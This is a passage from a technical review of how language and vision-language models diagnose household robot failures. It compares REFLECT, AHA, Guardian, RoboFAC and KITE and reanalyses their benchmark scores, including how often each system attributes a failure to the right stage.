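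| On top of | Under 5 cm | Over 70% of A's points lie within B's footprint, and over 70% lie above the top of B |
| Above, below | 5 to 40 cm | $y > 0.9$ for above, $y < -0.9$ for below |
| On the right, on the left | 5 to 40 cm | $x > 0.8$ for right, $x < -0.8$ for left |
| Occluding | 5 to 40 cm | 90% of A's points are closer to the camera than any of B's, and A's box in the image overlaps B's by more than 50% |
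| Near | 5 to 10 cm | None of the other relations holds |

A counts as "above" B if it lies within about 26 degrees of straight up from B. For "on the right", the tolerance is about 37 degrees. These rules are simple to compute, but they can produce odd descriptions. A pot that the gripper holds 4 cm over a burner can count as "on top of" it. Read literally, the rules also give no relation between two mugs 3 cm apart, because at that distance the program checks only for "inside" and "on top of".

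The program also combines camera images taken at different times. It adds an object when it first appears, merges new points into the existing entry if the object has stayed put, and replaces the entry if the object has moved by more than a set distance. If an object disappears from view while the robot is handling it, the program deletes the entry because the object's position is no longer known. Any other object that leaves the picture stays in the record at its last known position, so REFLECT can describe parts of the kitchen that the camera no longer faces. But if a person moved the pot after the robot turned away, the record would still show the pot in its old place, which is one reason the method has to assume that nothing else moves.

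The middle level of the summary contains captions of key frames. A moment becomes a key frame if any of three conditions holds:

- the scene graph differs from the one before it
- a sound event starts or ends
- the robot finishes executing a subgoal

Each caption follows a template with the time, the current action, the visible objects and their relations, what the gripper holds, and any sound. In one run of a boil-water task, captioning only selected frames reduced 44 seconds of recording to 15 captions. The choice of frames limits the information available to the language model later. If a gripper closes a centimetre too high and silently misses a cup, the graph may look the same before and after, and the miss gets no caption of its own until the subgoal ends.

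The highest level keeps only the observation from the end of each subgoal. Liu and colleagues added this level because a language model has difficulty working out what each low-level action should have achieved. It is easier to check whether the pot is in the sink after the subgoal "put pot in sink".

### Choosing between execution and planning

REFLECT uses the highest level of the summary to decide which kind of failure occurred. For each subgoal in turn, the language model receives the subgoal's text and the observation from the end of that subgoal. It must then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the robot achieved the subgoal. The model acts here as a verifier, which is a model that judges whether a step succeeded or a plan is correct.

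If the answer is "No", the program starts what Liu and colleagues call execution analysis. It gives the language model the captions up to that moment and prompts it to explain what happened and what caused the failure. If every answer is "Yes" but the task still failed, the program starts planning analysis. It gives the model the plan, the success condition and the final state of the kitchen, and prompts it to identify what was wrong with the plan. In both cases, the program then has the model pick out the relevant time steps.

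The prompt for execution analysis gives the model a history of the run but, as printed, leaves out the success condition. The prompt for planning analysis gives it the success condition but no history between the start and the end. The longer version of the planning prompt also includes the premise that "all actions in the robot plan were executed successfully". The model therefore has little opportunity to correct a wrong choice between planning and execution. If a skill failed and the verifier missed it, that premise rules out the true cause.

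REFLECT's rule also does not check preconditions, so a plan that never opens the fridge leads to execution analysis. The explanation may still be useful, because the captions can show that the fridge door is closed.

*Verify2Act* (2026), which tests a plan-checking model on a small arm that arranges coloured blocks, uses the opposite default. It counts a failed run as a planning failure if the plan would not have met the goal even if every skill had succeeded, and as an execution failure otherwise. If a robot drops a dirty mug that its plan never had it wash, the failure counts as execution under REFLECT's rule because a subgoal failed, but as planning under *Verify2Act*'s because the plan could not have worked. The choice of default matters only when both stages went wrong or when the faulty plan itself blocked a skill. For those runs, two papers may report different shares of planning failures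 even if the robots behaved identically.

### The dropped pot

Liu and colleagues print the full prompts for two failures of the boil-water task. The success condition in both is a pot filled with water on a burner that is turned on.

In one run, the robot fills the pot at the sink and drops it on the way to the stove. The verifier gives these answers:

| Time | Subgoal | Main facts in the text | Achieved? |
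|---|---|---|---|
| 00:18 | Pick up the pot | Pot in gripper | Yes |
| 00:25 | Put the pot in the sink | Pot inside sink, gripper empty | Yes |
| 00:28 | Turn on the faucet | Faucet on, pot full, sound of running water | Yes |
| 00:31 | Turn off the faucet | Faucet off, pot full | Yes |
| 00:34 | Pick up the pot | Pot in gripper | Yes |
| 00:44 | Put the pot on the fourth burner | All four burners off, gripper empty, no pot in view | No |

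The program stops checking at the sixth subgoal and starts execution analysis for 00:44. So far it has identified when a subgoal went unmet, but not why. The robot dropped the pot during the drive, and the list has no subgoal for the drive, so none of the six observations records the drop.

The key-frame captions fill this gap. In the caption for 00:34, the gripper holds a full pot. The caption for 00:36, when the robot is moving to the fourth burner, lists an empty gripper, an empty pot on a countertop, and the sound label "something drops". From these captions, GPT-4 infers that the robot dropped the pot at 00:36 and therefore had nothing to put on the burner at 00:44.

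This diagnosis also seems right under the earlier definition, because the plan was adequate and the robot should still have had the pot in its gripper when it reached the stove. But the skill that failed was the drive or the grip. The verifier's "No" was triggered by the subgoal of the putting-down skill, whose precondition was never met. An engineer who used only that answer would start with the wrong skill.

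### The pot on one burner and the flame on another

In the other run, the robot puts a full pot on the fourth burner but turns on the second. The verifier outputs "Yes" for all seven subgoals, so the program starts planning analysis. GPT-4 receives the final state and generates an explanation that the pot is not on the active burner. When prompted for the most relevant time, it returns 00:49, when the robot turned on the burner.

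The explanation describes the mistake correctly, but blaming the plan is debatable because the printed plan does not specify a burner. A robot that used the fourth burner for both steps would have followed the same plan and succeeded.

In the dropped-pot run, the sixth subgoal was to put the pot on the *fourth* stove burner. If the plan in the wrong-burner run had been equally specific, its last subgoal would have been to turn on the fourth burner. The final observation listed that burner as off, so a competent verifier should have returned "No", and REFLECT would have classified the same movements as an execution failure. If the last subgoal had instead specified the second burner, the verifier would have returned "Yes" and the planning label would clearly have been right.

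Numbering the burners in the plan seems feasible, since GPT-4's correction for this run turns off burner 2 and turns on burner 4. The "Yes" and "No" answers could then distinguish a planner that chose the wrong burner from a skill that pressed the wrong knob. The plan as printed doesn't number the burners, so the label depends on its vague wording as much as on what the robot did.

### The RoboFail data

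Liu and colleagues built a dataset, RoboFail, to test the method. They inserted 100 failures by hand in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, with ten failures for each of ten tasks. The tasks include toasting bread, making a salad, watering a plant and closing a laptop before turning on a television. Another 30 failures come from 11 tasks in a toy kitchen, where a person controlled a UR5e robot arm, following a prepared plan and imitating a robot policy.

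A person steered the arm to stage the real failures, so no grasping skill or planner could have caused them. Each label gives the failure that the researchers meant the episode to show. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether robots succeeded, accordingly classifies these episodes as planned, scripted failures. A method can do well on them by working out what the researchers intended, but failures of working robots may be less clear-cut.

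RoboFail also contains only failures. REFLECT starts from the premise that something went wrong, so its scores don't show how often it would find fault with a successful run. Later researchers have adapted the data to other formats. *ThinkAct* (2025), for example, turns the written annotations into 300 multiple-choice questions, which are easier than writing an explanation because the right answer is among the options.

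### Explanation and localization scores

Liu and colleagues report two diagnostic scores. The explanation score is the percentage of explanations that people judged correct and informative. Two groups of three people compared each generated explanation with the one in the dataset, and the majority decided, excluding "unsure" answers. Localization here means identifying a time step rather than a component, and its score is the percentage of runs in which the predicted time of failure fell within the range that the annotators had marked.

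In simulation, REFLECT explained 88.4% of execution failures and located 96.0%. It explained 84.2% of planning failures and located 80.7%. Liu and colleagues note that planning failures are harder to locate because a faulty plan often has no single moment when it goes wrong. If a plan omits washing the mug, the failure could be placed at any time before the coffee starts.

The paper gives percentages without case counts, but the counts can be inferred from the decimals. All the simulated scores except the 96.0% fit 43 execution failures and 57 planning failures, which add up to the 100 in the dataset. Out of 43 cases, 41 would give 95.3% and 42 would give 97.7%, so the 96.0% may be a misprint or use a different set of cases.

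The simulator also gave REFLECT the true identity and state of every object, information a real robot lacks, so REFLECT never mistook a pot for a bowl or a closed fridge for an open one. These scores therefore measure how well the summaries and the language model work when object perception is perfect.

For the real recordings, the program had to rely on learned detectors for objects, object states and sounds. The percentages for these recordings are consistent only with totals of 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures. The table gives the results, with reconstructed counts in brackets, for REFLECT and for versions with one part changed or removed.

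| Version | Execution: explained (of 16) | Execution: located | Planning: explained (of 14) | Planning: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 68.8% (11) | 93.8% (15) | 78.6% (11) | 78.6% (11) |
| Without sound | 50.0% (8) | 68.8% (11) | 78.6% (11) | 78.6% (11) |
| Subgoal observations only | 56.3% (9) | 62.5% (10) | 71.4% (10) | 78.6% (11) |
| One open question, no subgoal checks | 43.8% (7) | 81.3% (13) | 71.4% (10) | 78.6% (11) |
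| Language model writes the summary | 37.5% (6) | 75.0% (12) | 64.3% (9) | 71.4% (10) |
| Captions from an image-captioning model | 6.25% (1) | 25.0% (4) | 35.7% (5) | 57.1% (8) |

One case moves an execution score by about 6 points and a planning score by about 7. Without sound, REFLECT explained three fewer failures correctly and timed four fewer correctly. That fits the intuition that a microphone helps detect falling objects, but the sample is small. A score of 11 correct out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 86% (Wilson interval). For planning failures, most versions differ by at most one case.

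The cause of the captioning model's poor result is clearer. For one frame, it produced a caption describing a robot holding a bowl in a kitchen. REFLECT's text for the same frame included the open fridge door, the apple inside a white bowl and the dark blue bowl in the gripper. A language model given only the caption could not trace a failure to the open door.

REFLECT's explanation score for execution failures fell almost 20 points from simulation to reality, from 88.4% to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to perception errors and describe it as slight, which is accurate for the other three scores. REFLECT can identify when the mug fell without identifying that a knife was in the way. In the real kitchen, it located 15 of 16 execution failures and explained 11, so in at least four cases it found the right time but gave an explanation that the raters did not accept.

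The best evidence for checking subgoals before asking for a cause comes from simulated planning failures. The language model explained 35 of the 57 failures (61.4%) when asked a single open question, and 48 (84.2%) with the full procedure. Both methods were tested on the same recordings, and the difference is harder to attribute to chance than the differences in the real kitchen.

The choice of language model probably matters as well, though the published comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is hard to use. The GPT-4 row repeats the four real-world scores under different column headings, while GPT-3.5's percentages fit 23 execution cases and 27 planning cases, so the two rows do not seem to describe the same runs. An accompanying example of a toasting failure is more useful. GPT-3.5 wrote that the robot did not successfully put the bread in the toaster, which suggests that a skill failed. GPT-4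 wrote that the robot turned on the toaster before inserting the bread, which left the slice on top, so the steps were in the wrong order. A weaker model can therefore describe a real symptom and still change whether the failure appears to come from the plan or its execution.

### The missing score for the choice of stage

The published tables don't show how often REFLECT chose the right stage. They group results by the true type of failure and, within each type, cover explanations, failure times and corrections. A reader therefore cannot work out how many of the 57 planning failures REFLECT sent to planning analysis.

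The explanation score is a poor measure of how often REFLECT chooses the right stage. The version with one open question never chooses a stage, yet it explained 35 planning failures correctly. A misrouted run can also end in an acceptable explanation if the captions happen to show the cause. For the simulated data, the researchers could easily have produced the missing count by tabulating the true stage against the chosen one, because they had inserted each failure themselves and knew its type.

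Love and colleagues define a measure of this kind for their home-assistance robot, whose software has a separate explanation program for each component. Their "component explainer selection accuracy" is the share of cases in which the system picks the program for the component involved. A similar measure for REFLECT would give the share of failures that reach the correct analysis, regardless of how well GPT-4 then explains them.

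REFLECT's explanations often leave it unclear whether the plan or its execution failed. Liu and colleagues' project page includes examples from the real kitchen. One explicitly states that the plan lacks an action to close the fridge after the apple goes in. Another states that the robot "failed to close the microwave door before toggling it on", which could mean that the plan had no closing step or that the robot tried to close the door and could not. A third, about boiling water, attributes the failure to something falling at 02:43, "which might have been the pot or its contents". The cautious wording is appropriate because the sound label records only that something dropped. Raters could reasonably accept all three explanations as correct, but for the last two, an engineer would still have to look at the plan or the video before deciding what to repair.

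### How a few wrong answers change the stage

REFLECT reaches planning analysis only if the verifier answers "Yes" to every subgoal. This makes its choice of stage sensitive to small error rates. Take a run like the one with the two burners, in which every skill works and the plan is at fault. If the verifier wrongly answers "No" with probability $e$ on each of $n$ subgoals, and the errors are independent, the probability that the run goes to execution analysis by mistake is

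$$P(\text{misrouted}) = 1 - (1-e)^n$$

With seven subgoals and a 5% error rate, this is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. A 10% error rate would misroute 52% of such runs, and even a 1% rate would misroute about 7%. To keep misrouting below 5%, the verifier could give a false "No" to at most about 0.7% of subgoals. Longer plans would be misrouted more often. With 15 subgoals, a 5% error rate would misroute more than half.

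These figures assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent, so they are probably somewhat too high. If the detector cannot recognise a particular pot, the verifier may make several mistakes in one run and none in the next, but each run can be misrouted only once. REFLECT's own results also suggest a lower rate in simulation, where it correctly explained 84.2% of planning failures. If 30% of those failures had been misrouted, nearly half of the misrouted runs would still have needed a correct explanation to reach that figure. That is possible, but the simulation's perfect object detection must have made the verifier's task easier than it would be in a real kitchen.

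Pacaud and colleagues give some idea of accuracy on real images, using RoboFail's real recordings for 153 tests of whether a step succeeded and 30 tests of whether a plan was correct. GPT-4o judged 80% of the steps correctly, and their specially trained model judged 86% correctly. On the plans, the two scored 67% and 70%, a difference of one case. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, because they combine false "No" answers with false "Yes" answers, and because these models looked at images while REFLECT's verifier reads text. Still, error rates of 14 to 20% on steps are far above the fraction of a percent that reliable routing would need.

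The balance between the two kinds of error matters because they affect the diagnosis in opposite ways. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts are in contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge that the robot had succeeded. A verifier with this bias would rarely report a failure when a step had succeeded, but it would miss real failures.

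If the verifier overlooks an unmet subgoal, REFLECT can send an execution failure to planning analysis. In the dropped-pot run, only one subgoal was visibly unmet before the last step, turning on the burner, which the robot could still have done. Suppose the verifier missed the unmet subgoal 20% of the time and gave a false "No" to each of the other six 5% of the time. The run would then reach planning analysis with probability $0.2 \times 0.95^6$, or about 15%. The language model would have to explain what was wrong with a sound plan, on the premise that every action had succeeded.

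Verifier errors can also cause REFLECT to identify the correct stage but the wrong time. The robot achieved five subgoals before the pot failed to reach the burner. With a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false "No" among those five is about 23%. REFLECT would then correctly start execution analysis, but it would examine a moment at the sink when nothing had gone wrong, using captions that end before the drop. This run would count as a success if only the stage were scored, so stage accuracy would need to be reported alongside the localization score.

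### Limits that later systems tried to address

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-set spatial rules may not be adequate for more complicated rooms, and that the program needs a list of each object's possible states in advance. It cannot report that a mug is cracked, for example, if nobody listed "cracked". They also expect REFLECT to be less effective for failures of low-level control, because the text describes objects and their relations but not the details of the arm's movement.

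REFLECT is also limited to diagnosing failures after the run has ended. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics* (2025) uses REFLECT's simulated tasks to test a system that updates its scene graph continuously and checks preconditions and postconditions while the robot works. Checking preconditions would directly address the closed-fridge problem. However, the evaluation measures task completion, not whether the explanations were right, so it does not show which system diagnoses failures better.

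A more direct comparison is RONAR, the system introduced in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024). RONAR's text includes joint positions, speeds and motor effort as well as objects, which gives the language model some of the physical detail that REFLECT lacks. Its plan summary also lists earlier subgoals and their outcomes, so the model can connect a failure in one step with trouble in a previous one.

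RONAR also selects moments differently. It adds up unusually large changes in the camera image and in the robot's joints, and records a key event when the total passes a threshold or when the robot moves to a new step of its plan. Wang and colleagues found that, at their chosen threshold, this method reduced an average of about 1,018 frames per run to 30 but kept a frame within 1.5 seconds of only 62% of failures. Selecting frames only when the plan moved to a new step captured 57%. A language model may still infer a missed failure from its consequences, as GPT-4 might infer a drop from an empty gripper, but it has to guess the exact time.

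The researchers tested both systems, each using GPT-4o, on 70 runs of a Stretch home robot that put cups in a sink, microwaved food, hung up a hat and collected dirty clothes. The robot ran autonomously, unlike in RoboFail's real episodes, although the researchers rearranged the rooms to provoke failures. Human experts judged the answers. Both systems located failures about equally well, but RONAR did around 11% better at explaining them and at recognising risks beforehand. The exact scores appear only in a chart, and the test covered only one robot in one home.

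REFLECT also ran without sound, because the robot had no microphone. In REFLECT's own tests, removing sound reduced the number of correct explanations for real execution failures from 11 to eight, so the missing microphone may account for some of RONAR's advantage.

The comparison does not test whether a system can tell planning failures from execution failures. Wang and colleagues classify the robot's failures as navigation, detection or manipulation failures, and most were in manipulation. The data have no category for planning failures because the robot followed a fixed sequence of steps that the researchers had written for each task. RONAR's better explanations therefore concern what went wrong while the robot was carrying out those steps.

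## Models trained on manufactured failures

REFLECT relies on a general-purpose language model that was not trained to diagnose robots. Another approach is to train a VLM on labelled failures, but this takes thousands of examples, and real failures are hard to collect in such numbers. Most robot datasets contain successful demonstrations, and Pacaud and colleagues note that running a robot until it fails is slow and unsafe. Researchers therefore use a program to alter successful demonstrations so that they fail. If the program stops the gripper from closing, the example can be labelled "the gripper did not close" without anyone watching the recording to find the cause.

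A model trained on deliberately spoiled demonstrations is useful only if they resemble the failures of robots in actual use, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

### How FailGen spoils a demonstration

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2025) presents a VLM of the same name and FailGen, the program that made its training data. FailGen works on top of RLBench, a simulator of manipulation tasks in which each demonstration is a series of keyframes, or gripper poses that the robot must reach. The movement between two consecutive keyframes is a subtask, such as picking up a cube. REFLECT uses "key frames" differently, to mean moments picked for captioning.

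The researchers looked through large robot datasets and the runs of trained policies, and settled on seven failure modes:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | How FailGen produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | The gripper reaches the object but does not close | Leaves out the open and close commands |
| Slip | The object falls on the way to the next keyframe | Opens the gripper shortly after the grasp |
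| Misaligned keyframe | The gripper goes to the wrong place | Shifts the keyframe by up to 0.5 m along one axis |
| Incorrect rotation | The gripper is in the right place at the wrong angle | Adds up to 3.14 radians (180 degrees) of roll, pitch or yaw |
| Missing rotation | The gripper does not turn when it should | Holds the rotation fixed |
| Wrong action sequence | The robot acts out of order | Reorders the keyframes |
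| Wrong target object | The robot handles another object | Moves the keyframes to that object, keeping the relative pose |

FailGen applies each failure mode at every keyframe and uses the simulator's success check to find the changes that make the whole task fail. The check is necessary because a change to the motion may be harmless. For example, a gripper that comes down on a round cup from above can turn 90 degrees and still pick it up. For the changes that cause failure, FailGen combines a template describing the subtask with a sentence naming the failure mode. This process produced about 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks.

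Some of these failures are much cruder than a real miss. A gripper half a metre from the mug is easy to spot, but a robot in a kitchen may miss the handle by a centimetre. Duan and colleagues limited the shift to 10 cm for a smaller test set in ManiSkill, another simulator.

### What AHA sees and how it answers

AHA, described in a 2024 preprint by Duan and colleagues, receives one image containing a grid of smaller ones. Each row shows one camera's view and each column shows one keyframe, with time running from left to right. White patches fill the columns for keyframes the robot has not reached. AHA also receives text naming the current subtask, and it must output whether the subtask succeeded ("yes" or "no") and, if it did not, the reason. A typical training answer is "No, The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle".

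The grid lets the model compare earlier moments with later ones and use another camera's view when an arm blocks one, but each picture in it is small. Duan and colleagues give the image encoder's resolution as 256 by 256 pixels. With six keyframes side by side, each would be about 43 pixels wide, and if the camera covered a metre of table, one centimetre would take up less than half a pixel. When the researchers reduced the grid from three cameras to one, AHA's explanations matched the reference wording slightly better but scored slightly worse on a separate measure of meaning. The researchers attribute the improvement in wording to resolution.

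AHA copies the design of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. During training, the researchers kept the image encoder fixed and updated the language model and the layers connecting the two. They mixed in 665,000 general conversations about images and 100,000 object-finding examples, so the manufactured failures made up only about 6% of the data. The mixture seems to have preserved AHA's general ability, as intended, because AHA scored only about 1.5 points below a comparable LLaVA model on general image questions.

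### AHA's results on three test sets

The table shows how often each model gave the right yes-or-no answer.

| Test set | AHA-13B | GPT-4o with five examples | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailGen failures from 10 other RLBench tasks (11,000 pairs) | 70.2% | 61.1% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| FailGen failures from 4 ManiSkill tasks (130 pairs) | 100% | 97.1% | 68.8% | 2.2% |
| Real recordings from RoboFail (7 tasks) | 64.3% | 57.1% | 55.4% | 0.0% |

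LLaVA scored far lower than guessing would, probably because it often didn't answer the question. In one printed example, it described a robotic arm grabbing a hockey stick but never stated whether the grasp worked.

AHA's lead on RoboFail is small in absolute terms. The reported percentages all fit a total of 56 questions, which would mean AHA answered 36 correctly and GPT-4o with examples answered 32. A score of 36 out of 56 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 51% and 76%.

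The yes-or-no scores are also hard to interpret because Duan and colleagues describe their pairs as failures and don't report what share of the subtasks succeeded. If a test set contained only failures, a model could score 100% by always answering "No", and AHA's perfect score on ManiSkill-Fail would show very little. Its 70.2% on the first set means that AHA sometimes answers "Yes" or that the set includes successes. Without the breakdown, readers can't work out how often AHA would interrupt a robot that was doing fine.

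Duan and colleagues also scored the explanations, in part by how closely the wording matched a reference answer. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. In its common form, if that sequence has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

For the hockey stick, the reference is "No, the robot slip the object out of its gripper." AHA's answer was identical, including the grammatical mistake, and would score 1. GPT-4o's answer, "No, the robot arm fails to hold the hockey stick securely", is close in meaning but shares only four words in order, so it would score $8/21$, or about 0.38. AHA learned from the same templates that produced the references in the two simulated sets, so this measure overstates how much better it understands the failures. A language model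 that compared the answers by meaning put GPT-4o slightly ahead on the RLBench set, at 0.784 against 0.768. That measure isn't very stable. When the researchers swapped AHA's underlying language model for a similar one, its score for meaning on RoboFail rose from 0.465 to 0.605, while the yes-or-no accuracy barely moved.

### What AHA attributes

AHA explains why a subtask failed, but it does not identify whether the plan or a skill was responsible. Its prompt describes one subtask, and AHA takes that description as given. It has no written plan to compare with the user's request.

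Five of the seven failure modes concern how the gripper moved or held an object, and would normally count as execution failures under the earlier definitions. The other two, wrong order and wrong object, look more like planning failures, but FailGen produces them by altering motions. In one example, the robot moves a cube toward a drawer before opening it. The same pictures could come from a planner that listed the steps in the wrong order or from a controller that skipped a step in a correct plan. Pacaud and colleagues accordingly describe AHA's data as leaving out high-level planning failures.

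AHA's answer can still help if the engineer has the plan. When AHA reports a wrong action sequence, the engineer can check the order of the written steps. If the plan lists moving the cube before opening the drawer, the planner needs fixing. If it lists opening the drawer first, something went wrong after planning.

One application that Duan and colleagues tried comes closer to judging a plan. A planning program runs a candidate plan in a simulator, and AHA judges from pictures of the run whether it meets the user's goal. A "No" is evidence against the plan, since no real skill has run yet, although the simulator might also be wrong.

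### Guardian asks about the plan and each subtask separately

Pacaud and colleagues first posted their model, Guardian, in December 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. Pacaud and colleagues list it as accepted at WACV 2027, a computer vision conference. Guardian answers one question before the robot moves and another after each subtask:

$$\text{VLM}_{\text{plan}}(I_{\text{start}}, T, P) \rightarrow B_{\text{plan}}$$

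$$\text{VLM}_{\text{exec}}(I_{\text{start}}, I_{\text{end}}, T, P_i) \rightarrow B_{\text{exec}}$$

$I_{\text{start}}$ and $I_{\text{end}}$ are the images from before and after, $T$ is the task, $P$ is the whole plan, and $P_i$ is one subtask. $B_{\text{plan}}$ and $B_{\text{exec}}$ are the model's yes-or-no verdicts.

This arrangement comes close to stage attribution. If Guardian rejects the plan, the diagnosis is a planning failure, and if it accepts the plan but rejects a subtask, the diagnosis is an execution failure. The execution diagnosis depends on Guardian having been right to accept the plan. Suppose the plan never opens the fridge and Guardian misses the omission. The robot then fails to pick up the egg, Guardian correctly reports that the subtask failed, and the diagnosis is an execution failure even though the plan was at fault.

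Guardian's published accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers choose the stage in each test by presenting either a plan or a subtask.

### How Pacaud and colleagues made the data

The model's dataset, GuardianFail-36k, has 30,876 training examples and 6,000 more for validation and testing. About 59% of the training examples come from RLBench, and the rest come from BridgeDataV2, a collection of real robot recordings. Unlike Duan and colleagues' data, the dataset is balanced between successes and failures.

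A language model creates some of the planning failures by replacing one object, target location or target state in a plan's text with another that fits the scene. Simple rules create the rest by swapping, deleting or inserting steps. Unlike AHA's data, these examples give the model being trained an actual plan to judge.

For execution failures in the simulator, a program alters the robot's motion during one subtask, much as FailGen does. That isn't possible with recordings of a real robot. The researchers considered editing the images but judged current image-editing models physically unreliable, so they kept the recordings and changed either the subtask's description or the final image. They also obtained about 20% more successful examples by playing recordings backwards, so that "open drawer" became "close drawer".

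Each example also includes a reasoning trace, a short text that works through the evidence before the answer. A larger VLM, InternVL3-38B, wrote these traces. It received the images, the objects' locations, the robot's state and the reason for the failure, so it already had the answer and only had to write an argument that led to it. It checked a plan's steps one by one, and for a subtask it described the images from before and after, then compared them. The traces average 118 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than words).

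The researchers then trained InternVL3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, to produce both the trace and the answer. Training took six hours on four H100 GPUs.

### Guardian's accuracy

Pacaud and colleagues also built a new test set, UR5-Fail, with a real robot arm and three cameras. For the execution questions, 3D-LOTUS++, a system with a language-model planner and a learned motion policy, controlled the arm on 16 tasks, and people marked each subtask as a success or a failure. These execution failures were not staged. The researchers manufactured the planning failures by introducing errors into correct, human-written plans, using the same method as for the training data.

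| Test | Questions | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, execution | 153 | 86% | 80% |
| RoboFail, planning | 30 | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail, execution | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, planning | 140 | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA, execution | 357 | 85% | 79% |

Guardian's clearest leads are on RoboFail's execution questions and on RoboVQA, which contains recordings of a robot, a human arm and a person using a grasping tool. RoboFail has only 30 plans, so a measured accuracy of 70% on them is compatible with a true accuracy between about 52% and 83%. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the comparison with it doesn't show whether Guardian would still lead a current general-purpose model.

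Pacaud and colleagues list AHA's RoboFail score, 64%, beside Guardian's 86%. The 22-point gap is misleading because the two papers built different tests from RoboFail. GPT-4o scored 55% on AHA's version and 80% on Guardian's. Each on its own paper's version, AHA beat GPT-4o by about nine points and Guardian beat it by six.

The 64% comes from AHA's own paper, since Pacaud and colleagues did not run the model. Duan and colleagues call AHA open-source and refer readers to a project page, but Pacaud and colleagues write that neither the model nor its dataset is public. If they are right, AHA's scores have not been independently checked on newer tests.

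### Which failures Guardian misses

Guardian is better at confirming successes than at catching failures. Across four test sets, it accepted 91% of successful subtasks and 92% of valid plans, but caught only 76% of failed subtasks and 85% of faulty plans. The type of failure made a large difference:

| Execution failure | Caught | Planning failure | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 96% | Contradictory subtasks | 100% |
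| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% | Wrong object state or placement | 90% |
| Gripper does not close | 86% | Wrong order | 88% |
| Wrong object | 85% | Missing subtask | 86% |
| Wrong object state or placement | 61% | Wrong object | 63% |

The two weakest categories both depend on what the user wanted. If a robot puts the right pot on the wrong side of the stove, the movement looks finished, so the model has to compare the final position closely with the user's instruction. Choosing the wrong object in a plan is a similar grounding problem, since the step would be reasonable for some other object.

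These rates can be used to estimate how well the two questions would work together over a whole run. Suppose the plan is sound and all seven subtasks succeed. If errors are independent, Guardian would accept everything with probability $0.92 \times 0.91^7$, or about 48%, so about half of faultless runs would have at least one false alarm. In REFLECT's dropped-pot run, the sixth subgoal was the first to fail. The chance that Guardian would accept the plan and the first five subtasks, then catch the failure, is $0.92 \times 0.91^5 \times 0.76$, or about 44%. In some of the remaining runs, Guardian would correctly trace the failure to execution but flag the wrong subtask. As with REFLECT, the true figures would be somewhat better if errors cluster in particular scenes.

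### The effect of reasoning and separate images

Training on reasoning traces improved scores more on planning than on execution. Without traces, the model averaged 80% on execution and 78% on planning. With them, it reached 83% and 84%, but each answer took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.68. Pacaud and colleagues also trained a version that sometimes wrote a trace and sometimes answered directly. When answering directly, it scored 81% and 83% at the original speed, so it kept most of the planning benefit without writing out a trace.

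People then examined 300 of Guardian's traces and found that the final answer always agreed with the trace's conclusion. Pacaud and colleagues call this faithfulness, but agreement doesn't prove that the trace produced the answer, because a model could choose an answer from the images and write matching text. The traces are still useful for finding mistakes. When Guardian was wrong, the first error was usually in its description of the images (75% of errors on UR5-Fail, 68% on RoboFail and 93% on RoboVQA). An engineer who doubts a diagnosis should probably check first whether the trace gives the objects' positions correctly.

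Execution accuracy improved most when the model processed each image separately instead of combining several views into one grid, as AHA does. It rose from 74% to 83%. With only one camera, the difference was three points. This fits the earlier estimate of how little detail survives in each cell of AHA's grid, and it suggests that extra cameras help only if the model receives each image at a reasonable size. Planning accuracy rose only from 82% to 84%, as expected, since each planning question includes a single front view.

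### RoboFAC and KITE

AHA and Guardian work from still images, while Lu and colleagues trained their RoboFAC models on video and on more kinds of questions. For each simulated task, they wrote a program that moves the gripper through a series of target poses, then replaced part of it with code that makes an error at a chosen stage. They also steered a small real arm by hand to create failures. The data contain 8,960 failed runs in simulation and 480 on the real arm, along with 1,282 successes.

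Two of the eight question types ask what the task is and what its stages are. Four ask whether the run failed, what type of failure occurred, at which stage, and why. The last two ask for a correction, either as a sequence of subtasks or as directions for moving the gripper. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers for the explanations and corrections, and people reviewed the annotations.

In the first version of the paper, the larger model, RoboFAC-7B, averaged 79.1 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 57.4. The average combines multiple-choice accuracy with marks that a language model gave to written answers.

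The question about failure type is closer to stage attribution than any question AHA answers, because Lu and colleagues count skipped steps and wrong objects as task planning errors. But the model receives a video and no written plan, so, like AHA, it has difficulty tracing a skipped step to the planner or the controller.

*KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) uses the same videos to test a program that prepares evidence for a general-purpose VLM instead of training it. The program measures movement between frames and keeps up to eight moments at which movement peaks. For each moment, it marks the detected objects and draws a simple map of the scene from above. It also writes a text description of the robot, the spatial relations between objects and any changes in contact. The VLM receives the pictures, maps and text. REFLECT prepares evidence in a similar way, but its language model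 receives only text.

KITE infers changes in contact from two measurements. One is the overlap between the gripper's outline box and that of the nearest object, written $\text{IoU}$ (the shared area divided by the total area of both boxes). The other is the distance $d$ between their centres. Between one selected moment and the next, the program records

$$\gamma = \begin{cases} \text{gain} & \text{if } \Delta\text{IoU} \ge 0.1 \text{ and } \Delta d \le -0.15 \\ \text{loss} & \text{if } \Delta\text{IoU} \le -0.1 \text{ and } \Delta d \ge 0.15 \\ \text{stable} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

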